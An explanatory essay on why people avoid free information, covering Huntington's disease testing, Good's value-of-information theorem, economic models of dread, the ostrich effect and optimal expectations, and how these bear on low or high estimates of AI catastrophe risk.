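# Information Avoidance, the Ostrich Effect and Low Estimates of AI Risk

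## What is information avoidance, and why is it puzzling?

Information avoidance means declining information that one knows is available and free. Economists and psychologists have studied it mostly in medicine, where people at risk of a disease turn down tests, and in finance, where investors check their accounts less often when the market has fallen. Researchers call the investors' habit the ostrich effect. A similar claim about artificial intelligence is that some people rate the chance of an AI catastrophe low because they have not looked at the arguments that one could happen.

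Nancy Wexler, a neuropsychologist at Columbia University, led much of the work that made a test for Huntington's disease possible, but she did not take the test. Huntington's is an inherited brain disease that gradually destroys control of movement and eventually kills, and nobody has found a treatment that slows it. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of developing it. In 1968, when doctors diagnosed her mother, Wexler learned that she and her sister Alice faced that risk. She spent two decades collecting blood samples from large affected families around Lake Maracaibo in Venezuela, which led researchers to a genetic marker in 1983 and to the gene itself in 1993. Time's *Do They Really Want to Know*, published a month after Johns Hopkins Hospital first gave the marker test, reported that she was wavering, though she had always thought she would want the answer. "I preferred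 to meet the devil when he was on my doorstep," she later wrote in her memoir, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The researcher who didn’t want to know* (2026). *Haunted by a Gene* (Grady, 2020) reports that Wexler doubted she could have lived with the knowledge, and that she assumed she had escaped the disease because she felt fine.

A test result could have changed some of her decisions. The sisters had decided against children because of the risk, and Wexler told Grady that she very much regretted it. She did try a form of in vitro fertilisation in which the clinic tests the embryos, implants only the unaffected ones and never tells the parents what it found. That method offered her the practical benefit of the genetic information without the news, which shows that she was declining mainly the news itself. In 2019 she needed a diagnosis to join a trial of an experimental drug,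 so she asked a neurologist, who told her that she had the disease. The researchers stopped the trial before she could start because the drug was making people worse. She has not changed her mind about the test, which she told The Philadelphia Inquirer would have been too threatening to help.

### What counts as avoidance

*Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a survey of research in economics and psychology, defines avoidance by two conditions. The person must know that the information is available, and must either have free access to it or be someone who would turn it down even if access were free. Most failures to learn something do not meet both conditions.

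The first condition rules out people who don't know the information is available, such as a woman who has never heard that a test exists. They need not know what the information would show. A lecturer can know that the students' ratings are in without knowing whether they are any good. The second condition rules out cases where the price, time or effort explains the choice. Someone who skips an expensive test may be saving money or avoiding the result, and may even use the price as an excuse, to themselves as well as to others. Economists call it rational inattention when someone leaves a report unread because their time and attention are limited, and Golman and colleagues do not count this as information avoidance.

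Outsiders can rarely tell whether someone avoids information out of fear of the answer or for lack of time or money. The clearest evidence comes from people who give something up to stay uninformed. In an experiment by Eil and Rao that Golman and colleagues describe, participants took an IQ test or had other participants rate their looks, and then received a hint of how they had done. Those with a disappointing hint were less likely to ask for the full result, and some paid not to get it. Wexler's case is also evidence of avoidance, because her reasons concerned living with the answer rather than the trouble of giving blood. But she also mentioned the social consequences of a positive result, and Time raised the prospect that employers and insurers would demand the test, which would give people a practical reason to avoid it.

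Refusing to look is the most visible form of avoidance, but people can also ignore information that is within reach. In experiments from 1967, Brock and Balloun played speeches through static that listeners could clear by pressing a button repeatedly. Smokers worked harder to hear a speech denying that smoking causes cancer than one affirming it, and nonsmokers did the reverse. People can also avoid attending to something when they have nothing left to learn. Someone who knows their bank account is empty may still not want to open the bank's website.

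People can also avoid information by explaining it away. Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it does not. Each camp judged the unwelcome study to be weaker, and the two camps ended further apart than they began. This is not clear evidence of bias, because a reasonable person also doubts a source that contradicts much else they know. Golman and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the same evidence can move rational people in opposite directions because they started from different beliefs. An experiment by Babcock and colleagues largely avoids this problem. Negotiators read the file of a lawsuit, predicted the judge's ruling, with pay for accuracy, and then tried to settle. Those who learned before reading the file whether they were playing plaintiff or defendant were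 far more biased towards their own side than those who learned afterwards, and more of them failed to settle. Because the researchers assigned the roles, the negotiators' prior beliefs are unlikely to explain the difference.

People can also avoid information they already have by forgetting it. Shu and Gino paid participants by their performance on a task and let some of them cheat. The cheaters later recalled fewer items from a moral code, even when accurate recall earned them money. Some people also keep clear information from arising. Berglas and Jones praised participants for their success on an insoluble test, then offered them a choice of drugs before a second test. These participants were more likely than those who had taken a soluble test to choose the drug that would impair their performance, which gave them an excuse if they did badly.

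### Why free information should never hurt

In the standard theory of rational choice, a person picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. Information matters in this theory only because it may lead to a better choice. The expected improvement is the information's instrumental value, which can be zero but never negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in his 1967 note *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

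Suppose a person has a 20% chance of having an illness. The untreated illness would lower their well-being by 100 units. Treatment would lower it by 30 units and cure the illness completely. An accurate test is free.

| Policy | Loss if ill (20%) | Loss if healthy (80%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat without testing | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Test, then treat only if ill | 30 | 0 | 6 |

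Without the test, the best policy is to do nothing, which loses 20 on average. With it, the average loss is 6, so the test is worth 14.

The general proof works the same way. Without the information a person must choose one action to cover every possibility. With it, they can choose a separate action for each result, and since they remain free to choose the same action every time, the extra freedom cannot leave them worse off on average. In symbols, let f(j, k) be what action j pays when the test gives result k, weighted by the probability of that result. Then

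Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

On the left side, we choose the best action for each result and then add up the values. On the right, we add up each action's values across all the results and then choose the best single action. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that can set a different tax regime in each state. By its own measure, it can't do worse than if it had to impose one regime on the whole country. The two sides are equal when the same action is best whatever the result, in which case the information is worthless but harmless. In the example, if no treatment existed, the average loss would be 20 with or without the test.

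Because real tests make mistakes, we need to distinguish between prior and posterior probability. The prior is the probability a person assigns before taking a piece of evidence into account, here 20%, and the posterior is the probability they assign afterwards. Suppose the test flags 90% of ill people but also 10% of healthy ones. Among 1,000 people with this prior, it flags 180 of the 200 who are ill and 80 of the 800 who are healthy. So 180 of the 260 people who test positive are ill, a posterior of about 69%. Of the 740 who test negative, only 20 are ill, a posterior of about 3%. Treatment is worth its price whenever the probability of illness exceeds 30%, so only people who test positive should take it. The average loss is then 9.8, and the imperfect test is worth 10.2.

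Eighty healthy people lose 30 on a treatment they did not need, and they would have been better off without the test. The theorem guarantees a better outcome on average, but not in every case, a point that Ahmed and Salow make about a misleading racing tip. The posteriors also average out to the prior, since 260 people at 69% and 740 at 3% give 200 ill people in 1,000, the original 20%. So before seeing the result, a person who trusts the test cannot expect it to move their estimate in a particular direction.

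### Where the result stops

Good's proof depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook, and Skyrms sets out several of them in *The Value of Knowledge*. Looking must not change the thing being looked at. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which leaves it useless. The person must also expect to take in the result correctly and choose sensibly in light of it. Finally, the information must be free in time and effort as well as money. As Ahmed and Salow point out, this is why nobody has to read everything on a subject before writing a paper about it.

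Ahmed and Salow think that looking can still leave a person worse off. They imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand points to one of 60 positions, and an observer who can read it only to within one place. A bet on odd or on even costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of the three are even, so the observer bets on even and loses. If the hand is at 52, the observer bets on odd and loses. The observer loses wherever the hand points, so anyone who understands the set-up should refuse to look. But the example depends on the disputed premise that a person can receive evidence without being able to tell exactly what it was. An observer who knew that the glance had left only 52, 53 and 54 could work out that the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow admit that they cannot settle the dispute, and the puzzle has little to do with the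 reasons people give for skipping a medical test.

A more practical exception involves opponents. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee can fail in games because a player's choices change how likely the various states of the world are. Golman and colleagues give an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a union leader may choose not to poll the members about whether they would accept management's first offer, because he bargains better while their true minimum is uncertain. This reason doesn't apply to a person alone with a test result, who isn't bargaining with anyone.

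The theorem also assumes that people can ignore what they learn. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) deals with a cautious decision maker who uses a range of probabilities and judges each option by its worst case. Free information can harm this person if they are forced to act on it, but not if they can choose a policy that disregards it. Someone who tests positive for Huntington's can ignore the result in the sense of acting as they would have without it, but they can't help minding it. Alice Wexler, who also declined the test and turned out not to have the disease, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that "once you have that knowledge you can't take it back."

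Her remark concerns the most important assumption, that beliefs affect a person's welfare only through the decisions they lead to. Suppose, in the example with the accurate test, that bad news brings distress equivalent to a loss of 80, while good news brings no relief. The distress adds 16 (20% of 80) to the average loss from taking the test, raising it to 22, which is worse than the loss of 20 from doing nothing. The two options are equal when the distress is 70. Golman and colleagues regard such feelings as a legitimate part of welfare, so on their view avoiding information need not be a mistake. But this argument requires the distress from bad news to be much larger than the relief from good news, because good news is four times as likely in the example and a person who refuses the test goes on worrying.

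### Estimates of an AI catastrophe

A catastrophe estimate, often called p(doom), is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. It needs a time limit to mean much, since 5% by 2050 is a different opinion from 5% ever. The estimate is a posterior given the evidence and arguments the person has already considered, and it serves as the prior when they meet a new argument. It isn't based on a count of past cases, as the 20% in the medical example might be, so two people can study the same material honestly and still give very different estimates.

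The question of avoidance arises for AI because an estimate of catastrophic risk may never be checked against what happens. People who don't get tested for Huntington's disease eventually find out whether they have it. Wexler saw her own movements on video, and a neurologist later gave her the diagnosis. A weather forecaster who ignores half the data soon has a bad record. But if one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 1% and another puts it at 20%, a century without one would do little to show who was right, since both thought that outcome more likely. After an extinction, nobody would be left to compare the figures. Nearer forecasts, such as when a system will pass some test, can be checked, but they bear on the catastrophe estimate only indirectly. Someone who has skipped the alarming arguments can therefore hold a low estimate for life without events forcing a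 correction, and a worried person who has skipped the reassuring arguments can do the same with a high one.

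## Why would anyone refuse free information about a threat?

By Good's theorem, free information never makes a person's decisions worse on average, so someone who turns it down must want something other than better decisions. Economists and psychologists have proposed several explanations. In some, the person judges the threat accurately but wants to avoid feeling worse about it. In others, staying uninformed lets the person believe the threat is smaller than it is. The difference matters for risk estimates because someone can dread a medical test and still give the right odds of having the disease.

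### Dread of bad news

Anticipatory utility is the pleasure or distress that people feel now because of what they expect to happen later. Someone may enjoy looking forward to a holiday for weeks, or lose sleep over an operation a month away. In 2001 the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy added these feelings to expected utility theory by letting beliefs about the future affect a person's welfare directly, as well as through their decisions.

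This addition explains avoidance only if a person expects bad news to hurt more than equally large good news would help. If feelings rise and fall in proportion to the probability of illness, the fear from a bad result and the relief from a good one cancel out on average, because the probabilities a person might hold after the test average out to the one they held before it.

Kőszegi (2003), in *Health anxiety and patient behavior*, worked out what follows for patients. In his model, a patient's utility depends on how healthy she expects to be. She starts with accurate probabilities, interprets information correctly and chooses the best treatment given what she knows. Kőszegi calls her information-averse if each further drop in her expected health hurts more than the last. Let s be her health with the right treatment for her condition, and let L be the health she loses on average by choosing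 a treatment without a diagnosis. She refuses the diagnosis if

u(E[s] − L) > E[u(s)]

where E means the average and u is how she feels about the health she expects. The left side is how she feels without the diagnosis, and the right side is how she will feel on average after hearing it.

In the earlier example of a 20% chance of illness, she expects to lose 20 without the test, and either 30 or nothing once she has the result. She refuses the test if expecting to lose 30 feels more than five times as bad as expecting to lose 20. Her dread would have to be extreme because the test is so useful here. A milder aversion would be enough to make her refuse a less useful test.

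Suppose the untreated illness would cause a loss of 200 units instead of 100. Without the test, her best choice would be to take the treatment anyway, for a certain loss of 30. The worst test result would also leave her with a loss of 30, so she would take the test however anxious she was. Kőszegi proves that the same is true whenever a patient acting without a diagnosis would expect to be no healthier than after the worst diagnosis and the right treatment.

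Kőszegi's model differs most from standard economics in what it predicts about serious symptoms. In the standard account, people with worse symptoms should be more likely to see a doctor because they have more to gain. Kőszegi finds that anxiety can keep people away only when the news might be very bad. Minor news barely changes a patient's expectations, and over such a small range even a curved utility function is almost straight. Her hope of good news and fear of bad news therefore nearly cancel, while the practical benefit of going remains. A woman might be too afraid to show a doctor a lump in her breast, but go without hesitation about an equally annoying inflammation. Anxiety also would not keep her from a test for something that doctors can cure completely, since no result would be bad news, or from wearing sunscreen, which requires no information about her own health.

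Under some further assumptions, the patient will go to the best doctor available or to none, rather than to a bad doctor to learn less. But if only the worst findings frighten her, she may want only a limited amount of information. Kőszegi thinks fear is a plausible reason patients delay and decline tests, but he doesn't claim that the medical evidence proves it.

### Putting off bad news

Some people intend to find out eventually but would rather wait. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, modelled an investor who hears how the stock market has done and then decides whether to check her own shares. If she doesn't check, she learns the result later anyway. Galai and Sade had coined the term "ostrich effect" in 2003 for pretending that risky financial situations do not exist, and Karlsson and colleagues extended it to avoiding any information that people fear will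 be distressing.

In their model, looking makes an investor feel the news more strongly, because knowing about a loss feels worse than suspecting one, and knowing about a gain feels better. Looking also changes her reference point, the level of wealth she treats as normal. If she looks, she adjusts to her new wealth at once, but if she doesn't, she still partly compares herself with her old wealth and feels some of the gain or loss later.

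Suppose that looking makes news feel 50% stronger, that an investor who doesn't look puts off feeling 20% of the market's movement, and that losses hurt twice as much as gains please. Her own shares are equally likely to have done 5 better or 5 worse than the market.

| Market news | Total feeling if she looks now | Total feeling if she waits |
|---|---|---|
| Up 10 | 15 | 10.5 |
| Flat | −3.75 | −2.5 |
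| Down 10 | −30 | −25.5 |

After a rise of 10, she looks. Looking gives her 15 now and nothing later, while waiting gives her 10 now and an average of 0.5 later, when she will get either a pleasant surprise of 7 or an unpleasant one of 3 that counts double. After a fall, she waits, because knowing about a loss for certain feels worse than expecting it. She also waits when the market is flat, because she expects no gain that looking could magnify and her own shares might disappoint her.

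If we ignore the extra weight on losses, looking changes her total feeling by (α − θ) times the market's movement, where α is the extra force of news she has looked at, here 0.5, and θ is the share of the movement left to feel later, here 0.2. Because α is larger than θ, looking makes her feel better after a rise and worse after a fall, which produces the ostrich effect. If θ were larger, she would check promptly after a fall to get it over with and leave good news for later.

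The distinctive prediction is that the same person will seek or avoid the same information depending on what she has already heard. Her expectations are accurate on average, because until she looks, she assumes that her shares have done as well as the market. If she needs the information for her next investment decision, she may look despite her feelings.

### Regret and obligation

People also refuse news that might please them. Some expectant parents don't want to know their baby's sex before birth, and fear is an unlikely reason. In *Cassandra’s Regret*, Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2017) propose that people refuse both good and bad news because they expect to regret finding out. Someone might decline to learn when they will die because they expect to wish they had never asked, or decline to learn their baby's sex because they would lose the suspense and surprise. Fradera (2017), in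 *Heads in the sand*, reads the research as showing that people often refuse because they fear what they might discover and fear wishing they had never known.

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero surveyed more than 2,000 people in Germany and Spain. According to Scientific American, 90% would not want to know when their partner would die or from what cause, and 87% would not want to know the date of their own death. More than 86% would not want to know whether and when they would divorce. Nobody can actually provide this information, so these answers are weaker evidence than refusals of a real test. But the information would have obvious practical value, for example in deciding how much to save.

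Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero point out in *Uncertainty about paternity* that a man who doubts he is his child's biological father can easily find out with a DNA test, and that theories in which people dislike ambiguity imply that he would. But the answer can lead to litigation, divorce or disinheritance, so he may regret asking. The regret theory differs most clearly from Kőszegi's when no result would be bad. Kőszegi's patient would then always accept useful information, but someone who values surprise might still refuse it.

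Knowledge can also create an obligation to act. Golman and colleagues give the example of prosperous people who avoid poor neighbourhoods because seeing how the residents live might make them feel guilty and compel them to give to charity. They also mention a deceived lover who ignores the signs of an affair because knowing would force him to act, and he would rather keep the relationship.

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested this motive in a 2007 experiment on what they called moral wiggle room. Participants chose between two payments to themselves, and could find out for free how each choice would affect an anonymous partner. Many chose not to find out and took the larger payment, although most participants who saw both people's payments from the start chose the fair split. Vu and colleagues pooled later experiments of this kind in a 2023 meta-analysis. A large minority of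 participants declined to look, and people were less generous when they could stay ignorant than when the researchers told them the consequences.

If people avoid information to escape a duty, they should stop avoiding it when they could do nothing about the answer. Dread should make them avoid it more in that case, because bad news they can't act on causes distress without any practical benefit. Someone escaping a duty also doesn't need to believe that their choice is harmless, as long as they can say they didn't know.

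### Protecting a self-image

Some participants in Eil and Rao's experiment paid not to learn how they ranked for intelligence or looks. They had no disease to fear, so they presumably wanted to keep thinking well of themselves. Kőszegi notes that this motive is mathematically much like anxiety, since in both cases people get pleasure or pain from their beliefs. But the two motives lead people to avoid different facts. Information threatens someone's self-image only if it reflects on their own ability or character, and it can hurt even if it will never affect their future. For example, a lecturer with a secure job may still not want to read the students' ratings.

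People can also protect their self-image by learning less from bad news about themselves than from good news. In an experiment that Golman and colleagues describe, Mobius and co-workers gave participants hints about their own ability. Participants changed their estimates of that ability less than probability theory requires, especially after bad hints, so they would tend to end up overestimating it.

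People also learn unevenly about things unrelated to themselves. Peysakhovich and Karmarkar asked people how much they would pay for a gamble that they would win if a red ball was drawn from an urn of 100 balls, telling them only the minimum and maximum number of red balls. Participants offered more when the researchers raised the minimum, as they should, but did not offer less when the researchers lowered the maximum. The contents of an urn don't affect anyone's self-image, so participants were probably just believing what they hoped was true.

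The desire to protect their self-image can also lead people to avoid either alarming or reassuring information. Golman and colleagues cite studies in which managers avoided arguments against decisions they had provisionally made. For the same reason, people who have committed to an estimate of a risk could ignore alarming arguments if the estimate is low, or reassuring ones if it is high.

### Optimal expectations

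Karlsson and colleagues mention a 1982 model by George Akerlof and William Dickens in which workers in dangerous jobs play down risks they cannot avoid. In 2005 Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker published a more general model, called optimal expectations, in which people act as if they chose their beliefs, balancing the pleasure of anticipation against the harm from worse decisions. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2011) adapts this model to explain why few people at risk of Huntington's disease take the genetic test.

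In their version, a person will turn out to be sick or healthy, and the true probability of sickness is p. The person first decides whether to take a perfectly accurate test, which requires C in money or time. They then act as a healthy or a sick person would, for example by working to the usual age or retiring early. While they wait, they feel good or bad about the future they expect. Finally they learn the truth and live with the result.

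| | Turns out healthy | Turns out sick |
|---|---|---|
| Acts healthy | 1 | −Ω |
| Acts sick | 1 − Φ | 0 |

Ω is the loss from acting healthy when sick, and Φ is the loss from acting sick when healthy. Both are less than 1, so being healthy matters more than choosing the right action. The weight on anticipation, δ, ranges from 0 for someone who doesn't care about anticipation to 1 for someone who cares about it as much as about the result.

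Without the test, the person can hold a belief π about the probability of sickness that differs from p. They choose their action by π, and they also feel good or bad according to π. But what eventually happens to them depends on p. A person who believes that the risk is zero acts healthy and looks forward to the best outcome, which is worth 1. Their total utility is

δ + (1 − p) − pΩ

With the test, they can no longer pretend. They choose the right action, so they get 1 if healthy and 0 if sick, and they anticipate the same. On average their total is

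(1 + δ)(1 − p) − C

Subtracting the first total from the second leaves p(Ω − δ) − C, so the person takes the test only if

p(Ω − δ) > C

If the result is good, the test changes nothing, because the person already felt and acted healthy. If the result is bad, which happens with probability p, they gain Ω by acting correctly and lose δ because they can no longer look forward to good health.

Suppose that Φ and Ω are both 0.6, δ is 0.5 and the test is free.

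| True risk | Choice | Anticipation | Eventual result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No test | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 50% | Test | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 80% | No test | 0.50 | −0.28 | 0.22 |
| 80% | Test | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The test is worth 0.05 to this person at a risk of 50% and 0.08 at a risk of 80%. Someone who put no weight on anticipation would value it at 0.30 at a risk of 50%, six times as much, so a fairly small cost could deter the first person but not the second. If δ is larger than Ω, the person refuses even a free test. With δ at 0.7, for example, the test is worth −0.05 at a risk of 50%, and the person would give up as much as 0.05 to avoid it.

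Anticipation has this effect only because an untested person can believe something false. Suppose someone with δ at 0.5 had to believe the true figure of 50%. Without the test they would expect an average result of 0.20, and anticipating it would add 0.10, for a total of 0.30. The test would raise the total to 0.75, so they would value the test at 0.45, more than someone who didn't care about anticipation would.

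The formula applies only while the person prefers to believe that the risk is zero. As p rises, acting healthy becomes more and more costly, and eventually it is better to act sick. The person then holds the most cheerful belief that still justifies acting sick, which is Φ/(Φ + Ω), or 50% in the example. The switch comes at

p* = Φ/(Φ + Ω) + δΦ(1 + Ω)/(Φ + Ω)²

which is about 0.83 here, so both rows of the example fall below it. The working paper prints (1 − Ω) where this formula has (1 + Ω), but its own inequality gives the plus sign, and so does its formula for the case where Φ and Ω are equal. The minus sign would put the switch at 0.58, and a person with an 80% risk would then appear to act sick. Above the true switching point, the person already acts sick and has less to gain from the test, which is worth only 0.01 at a risk of 90%.

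Oster and colleagues say that people need not consciously choose a belief in this way. A person might reach the same belief by ignoring signs that contradict it, for example by putting a tremor down to tiredness. The model requires only that the person acts as if the risk were lower than it is. It also assumes that people cannot unlearn a result, which suits a conclusive genetic test. Oster and colleagues suggest that a less accurate test would limit wishful beliefs but not rule them out.

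The model makes two predictions that help to separate it from the others. The first is that interest in the test can rise with risk. In the example, a person who puts no weight on anticipation values the test at 0.30 when the risk is 50%, but at only 0.12 when it is 80%, because at that risk they already act as if they were sick. The person with optimal expectations values it more at 80% than at 50%. Oster and colleagues found that people with clearer signs of Huntington's disease were more likely to take the test, though few took it at any level of risk.

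The other prediction is that people who refuse a test while they are uncertain may take it after a doctor tells them they are sick, because they no longer have a comforting belief to protect. They might want proof for a disability claim, for instance. The cost of the test cannot easily explain this, since the test costs the same at both times and knowing early should be worth more than having proof later.

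### Which explanations make an estimate too low?

Oster and colleagues also considered a model of wishful thinking by the economist Guy Mayraz, in which people overrate the chance of the outcome they want but don't trade good decisions for comfort. Their odds of being sick are the true odds divided by a fixed factor. If the factor is 4, someone with a true risk of 50% believes it is 20%, and someone with a true risk of 80% believes it is 50%. They would accept a free test, because they see some chance that it will improve their decisions and they don't mind losing a comforting belief. They would refuse a test only if it cost more than they thought it was worth, given their mistaken estimate of the risk. Oster and colleagues describe another difference, which their data could not test. A person with optimal expectations could in principle state the true risk if pushed, but Mayraz's wishful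 thinker no longer knows it.

Kőszegi's anxious patient, by contrast, has no mistaken belief. If her risk is 50%, she will say so and choose her lifestyle accordingly, while refusing the test that would tell her whether she has the disease. People who fear regret or want to escape a duty can also give accurate odds. Some of these people will have the disease and others won't, but their estimates will be right on average. People who avoid information to protect their self-image will give wrong estimates if they discount bad hints, but not if they take every hint at face value and then decline to hear more.

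Refusing information is weak evidence that a person underestimates a risk. Better evidence is a gap between their estimate and what they already have reason to believe. Oster and colleagues could look for such a gap because neurologists had examined the people who gave the estimates. No examination can establish the true risk of an AI catastrophe, so it is much harder to tell someone who is avoiding distress from someone who is fooling themselves.

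Of the two models that involve false beliefs, only Mayraz's formula can explain an estimate of risk that is too high. In optimal expectations, a person never overestimates the risk. Mayraz's formula allows for pessimists, who multiply the odds of the bad outcome instead of dividing them. With the same factor of 4, a pessimist would turn a true risk of 20% into 50%.

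## How common is avoiding medical and genetic results, and what do the untested believe?

Oster and colleagues (working paper 2011, American Economic Review 2013) studied 1,001 people who knew that Huntington's disease ran in their family and had not taken the genetic test. They compared participants' estimates of their own risk with a neurologist's assessment. When the neurologist was at least 99% confident that participants had the disease, those participants put their chance of carrying the gene at 52% on average, and 11% of them said they had no chance of carrying it.

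The disease occurs when three chemical letters, C, A and G, repeat too many times in a stretch of one gene. The clinical primer *Huntington's disease* puts the usual number of repeats at about 18 to 20 and the threshold for the disease at 36. One faulty copy of the gene is enough, so a patient's child has a 50% risk. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and death follows about 20 years later. Since 1993 laboratories have been able to count the repeats in a blood sample. The count also gives a rough idea of when symptoms will start, because people with more repeats fall ill earlier.

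### How the study worked

The data came from the Prospective Huntington At Risk Observational Study (PHAROS), which the Huntington Study Group, a research network, ran at about 40 sites in the United States and Canada from 1999 to 2010. Participants had study visits roughly every nine months. Their average age was 42, about two-thirds were women, and they averaged 15 years of education.

At each visit, participants rated their chance of carrying the mutation from 0 to 100 and reported whether they had taken the genetic test since the last visit. Every year or two they also filled in a questionnaire about life events, such as pregnancy, divorce and retirement.

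An investigator then examined their eye movements, walking and involuntary movements, and gave them a motor score from 0 (no signs of the disease) to 154. The investigator also rated how confident they were that the participant had the disease on a five-step scale, from no abnormalities to at least 99% confidence. Investigators did not know who carried the gene, and nobody told participants their ratings. The researchers analysed everyone's DNA but never revealed individual results, so participants who wanted to know whether they carried the gene had to take a test outside the study.

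### Who took the test

About 7% of participants in the PHAROS study took the test for Huntington's disease over ten years, and about 5% took it before showing any signs of the disease. Other estimates are higher. Georgetown University Medical Center's *Why Adults at Risk for Huntington's Disease Choose Not to Learn* (2019) gives 10–15% of people who know they are at risk, a British primer gives under 20%, and *It's being part of the big picture*, a study of volunteers for Huntington's research, gives 15–26%. The PHAROS figure may be lower partly because the study admitted only people who had not yet been tested. By all these estimates, most people at risk do not take the test.

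Money and time explain little of this avoidance. The laboratory charged $200 to $300, and the consultations that most centres require might have doubled the total. Insurance would have covered it, although many people paid for it themselves, probably to keep the result private. When they enrolled, 20% of participants said the financial cost was an important reason for not taking the test and 8% said the time was, while 60% said they preferred to live with uncertainty. In Canada, where national health care removes most of the worry about insurance, about 7% took the test, compared with about 5% in the United States.

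Taking the test can still have drawbacks besides its price. British insurers may ask for the result when someone wants more than £500,000 of cover, and a positive result can tell relatives something about their own risk that they had decided not to find out. But Karen Anderson of Georgetown and her co-workers analysed the reasons 733 PHAROS participants gave for not being tested, and these were mostly different. Participants felt that no effective treatment existed and that they would not be able to undo the knowledge. Because nothing could be done about a positive result, these reasons fit dread of bad news better than a wish to escape a duty.

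Participants with stronger signs of the disease were more likely to take the test before their next visit, though even in the group with the strongest signs, fewer than one in ten did. In the working paper, Oster and colleagues also compared each person's visits and found the same pattern, so other differences between people with and without signs do not fully explain it. People also tended to take the test after their signs had worsened. This pattern would be less surprising if the disease were curable, because people at high risk would have the most to gain from treatment.

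Good news did not have the same effect. People who carry the gene usually have symptoms by late middle age, so each year without them makes a person less likely to be a carrier. Oster and colleagues calculate that the risk for a person without signs falls from 49% in their late twenties to 37% in their early forties and 4% in their late fifties. Yet older participants without signs were no more likely to take the test than younger ones, although the ostrich effect would suggest more testing as the outlook improved. Older people may have had less use for the result because they had already made decisions about children and careers.

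People were much more willing to take the test once they accepted that they were ill. Of the participants who acknowledged having symptoms, 30% had taken it. In COHORT, another study of Huntington's families, 75% of untested people who noticed symptoms went on to take the test. The optimal expectations model predicts this, but doctors also routinely use the test to confirm a diagnosis, so some of these patients may have been following medical advice.

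### What the untested believed

Participants with few signs of the disease put their risk at about 40% on average, while Oster and colleagues put it at 50%. As the signs became stronger, the actual risk rose towards 100%, but the average stated risk rose only to a little over 50%. After adjusting for characteristics such as age, Oster and colleagues estimated that stated risk rose by about 0.09 percentage points for each percentage point of actual risk, so a 40-point rise in actual risk went with a rise of less than 4 points in stated risk. The published article and the working paper give the same figures.

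Participants could not have known everything the investigator saw, such as small abnormalities in eye movement that they had never noticed. Oster and colleagues allowed for this when they calculated the actual risk at each motor score. For example, if a score implied a 90% chance of carrying the gene but only half of the people with that score noticed any symptoms, they would set the actual risk at 70%, halfway between 90% and the original 50%. They estimated the share who notice symptoms from people who already knew they carried the gene. These people probably watch themselves more closely, so the calculation may still overstate how much untested participants noticed.

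This correction does not apply to the most striking result, the average of 52% among people with near-certain signs, because that comparison uses the investigators' confidence ratings. Signs that convince a neurologist are often visible to other people, and many participants had presumably watched a relative develop the disease. Wexler's case also suggests that people who know the signs can still overlook them.

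The disease may explain some of the gap, since it impairs thinking. Oster and colleagues reply that the stated risk also did not rise among people with low motor scores, who were unlikely to be too impaired to understand the question. They add that confusion would not consistently push the answers down. This second reply is weak for people with near-certain signs, because when the right answer is 99%, almost any mistake will be too low. People may also have repeated the 50% that families learn as the inherited risk. But when Oster and colleagues left out everyone who answered 50%, the averages were about 37% for the people with the fewest signs and 52% for those with the most.

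The gap among people with few signs may not be a mistake. Oster and colleagues compare the average answer of 40% with the 50% risk at birth. But they also calculate that someone in their early forties without signs has a risk of about 37%, and the average participant was 42. Dorsey (2012), in *Characterization of a Large Group of Individuals with Huntington Disease*, reported similar results from COHORT for 336 people who had a close relative with the disease but had no diagnosis themselves and had not sought the test. Of these, 112, or one in three, carried the expanded gene. If the PHAROS participants resembled them, the average stated risk across all visits, 42.7%, was not too low overall.

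So the main error was that people's estimates barely responded to the signs in their own bodies. This made the estimates far too low for people who were becoming ill. It could also have made them too high for healthy people in their fifties, if they also estimated their risk at near 40% when it was actually 12% or less. The published comparison sorts people by motor score, not age, so it doesn't show whether this happened. Checking this would help test the optimal expectations model, which rules out overestimates.

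### Living as though free of the gene

Survey answers can be careless, so Oster and colleagues also looked at what participants did. They first compared people who were certain they carried the gene with people who were certain they did not. Those certain they carried it were more likely to have retired, divorced, made a major financial change or changed their recreation in the past year, and those under 40 in this group were more likely to report a pregnancy. Oster and colleagues suggest that people who expect a short life may have children sooner, but the pregnancy result is based on few people.

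They then asked whether people who did not know fell in between. The table covers untested participants with motor scores above 11, whose actual risk was more than 90%. Each figure is the difference, in percentage points, from people who knew from testing that they did not have the gene.

| Event in the past year | Certain they carry the gene | Uncertain, with the strongest signs |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy (self or partner, under 40) | 20.0 | 6.0 |
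| Divorce | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Retirement | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| Major financial change | 15.8 | 1.2 |
| Change in recreation | 11.7 | 1.0 |
| All five together | 10.2 | 1.9 |

Only the difference for retirement is statistically significant in the last column. On the other measures, people with a risk above 90% were not clearly different from people who knew they were healthy. Contrary to the article's general claim, they retired more often than people free of the gene, though less often than known carriers. The estimates for pregnancy are too imprecise to say much about either group.

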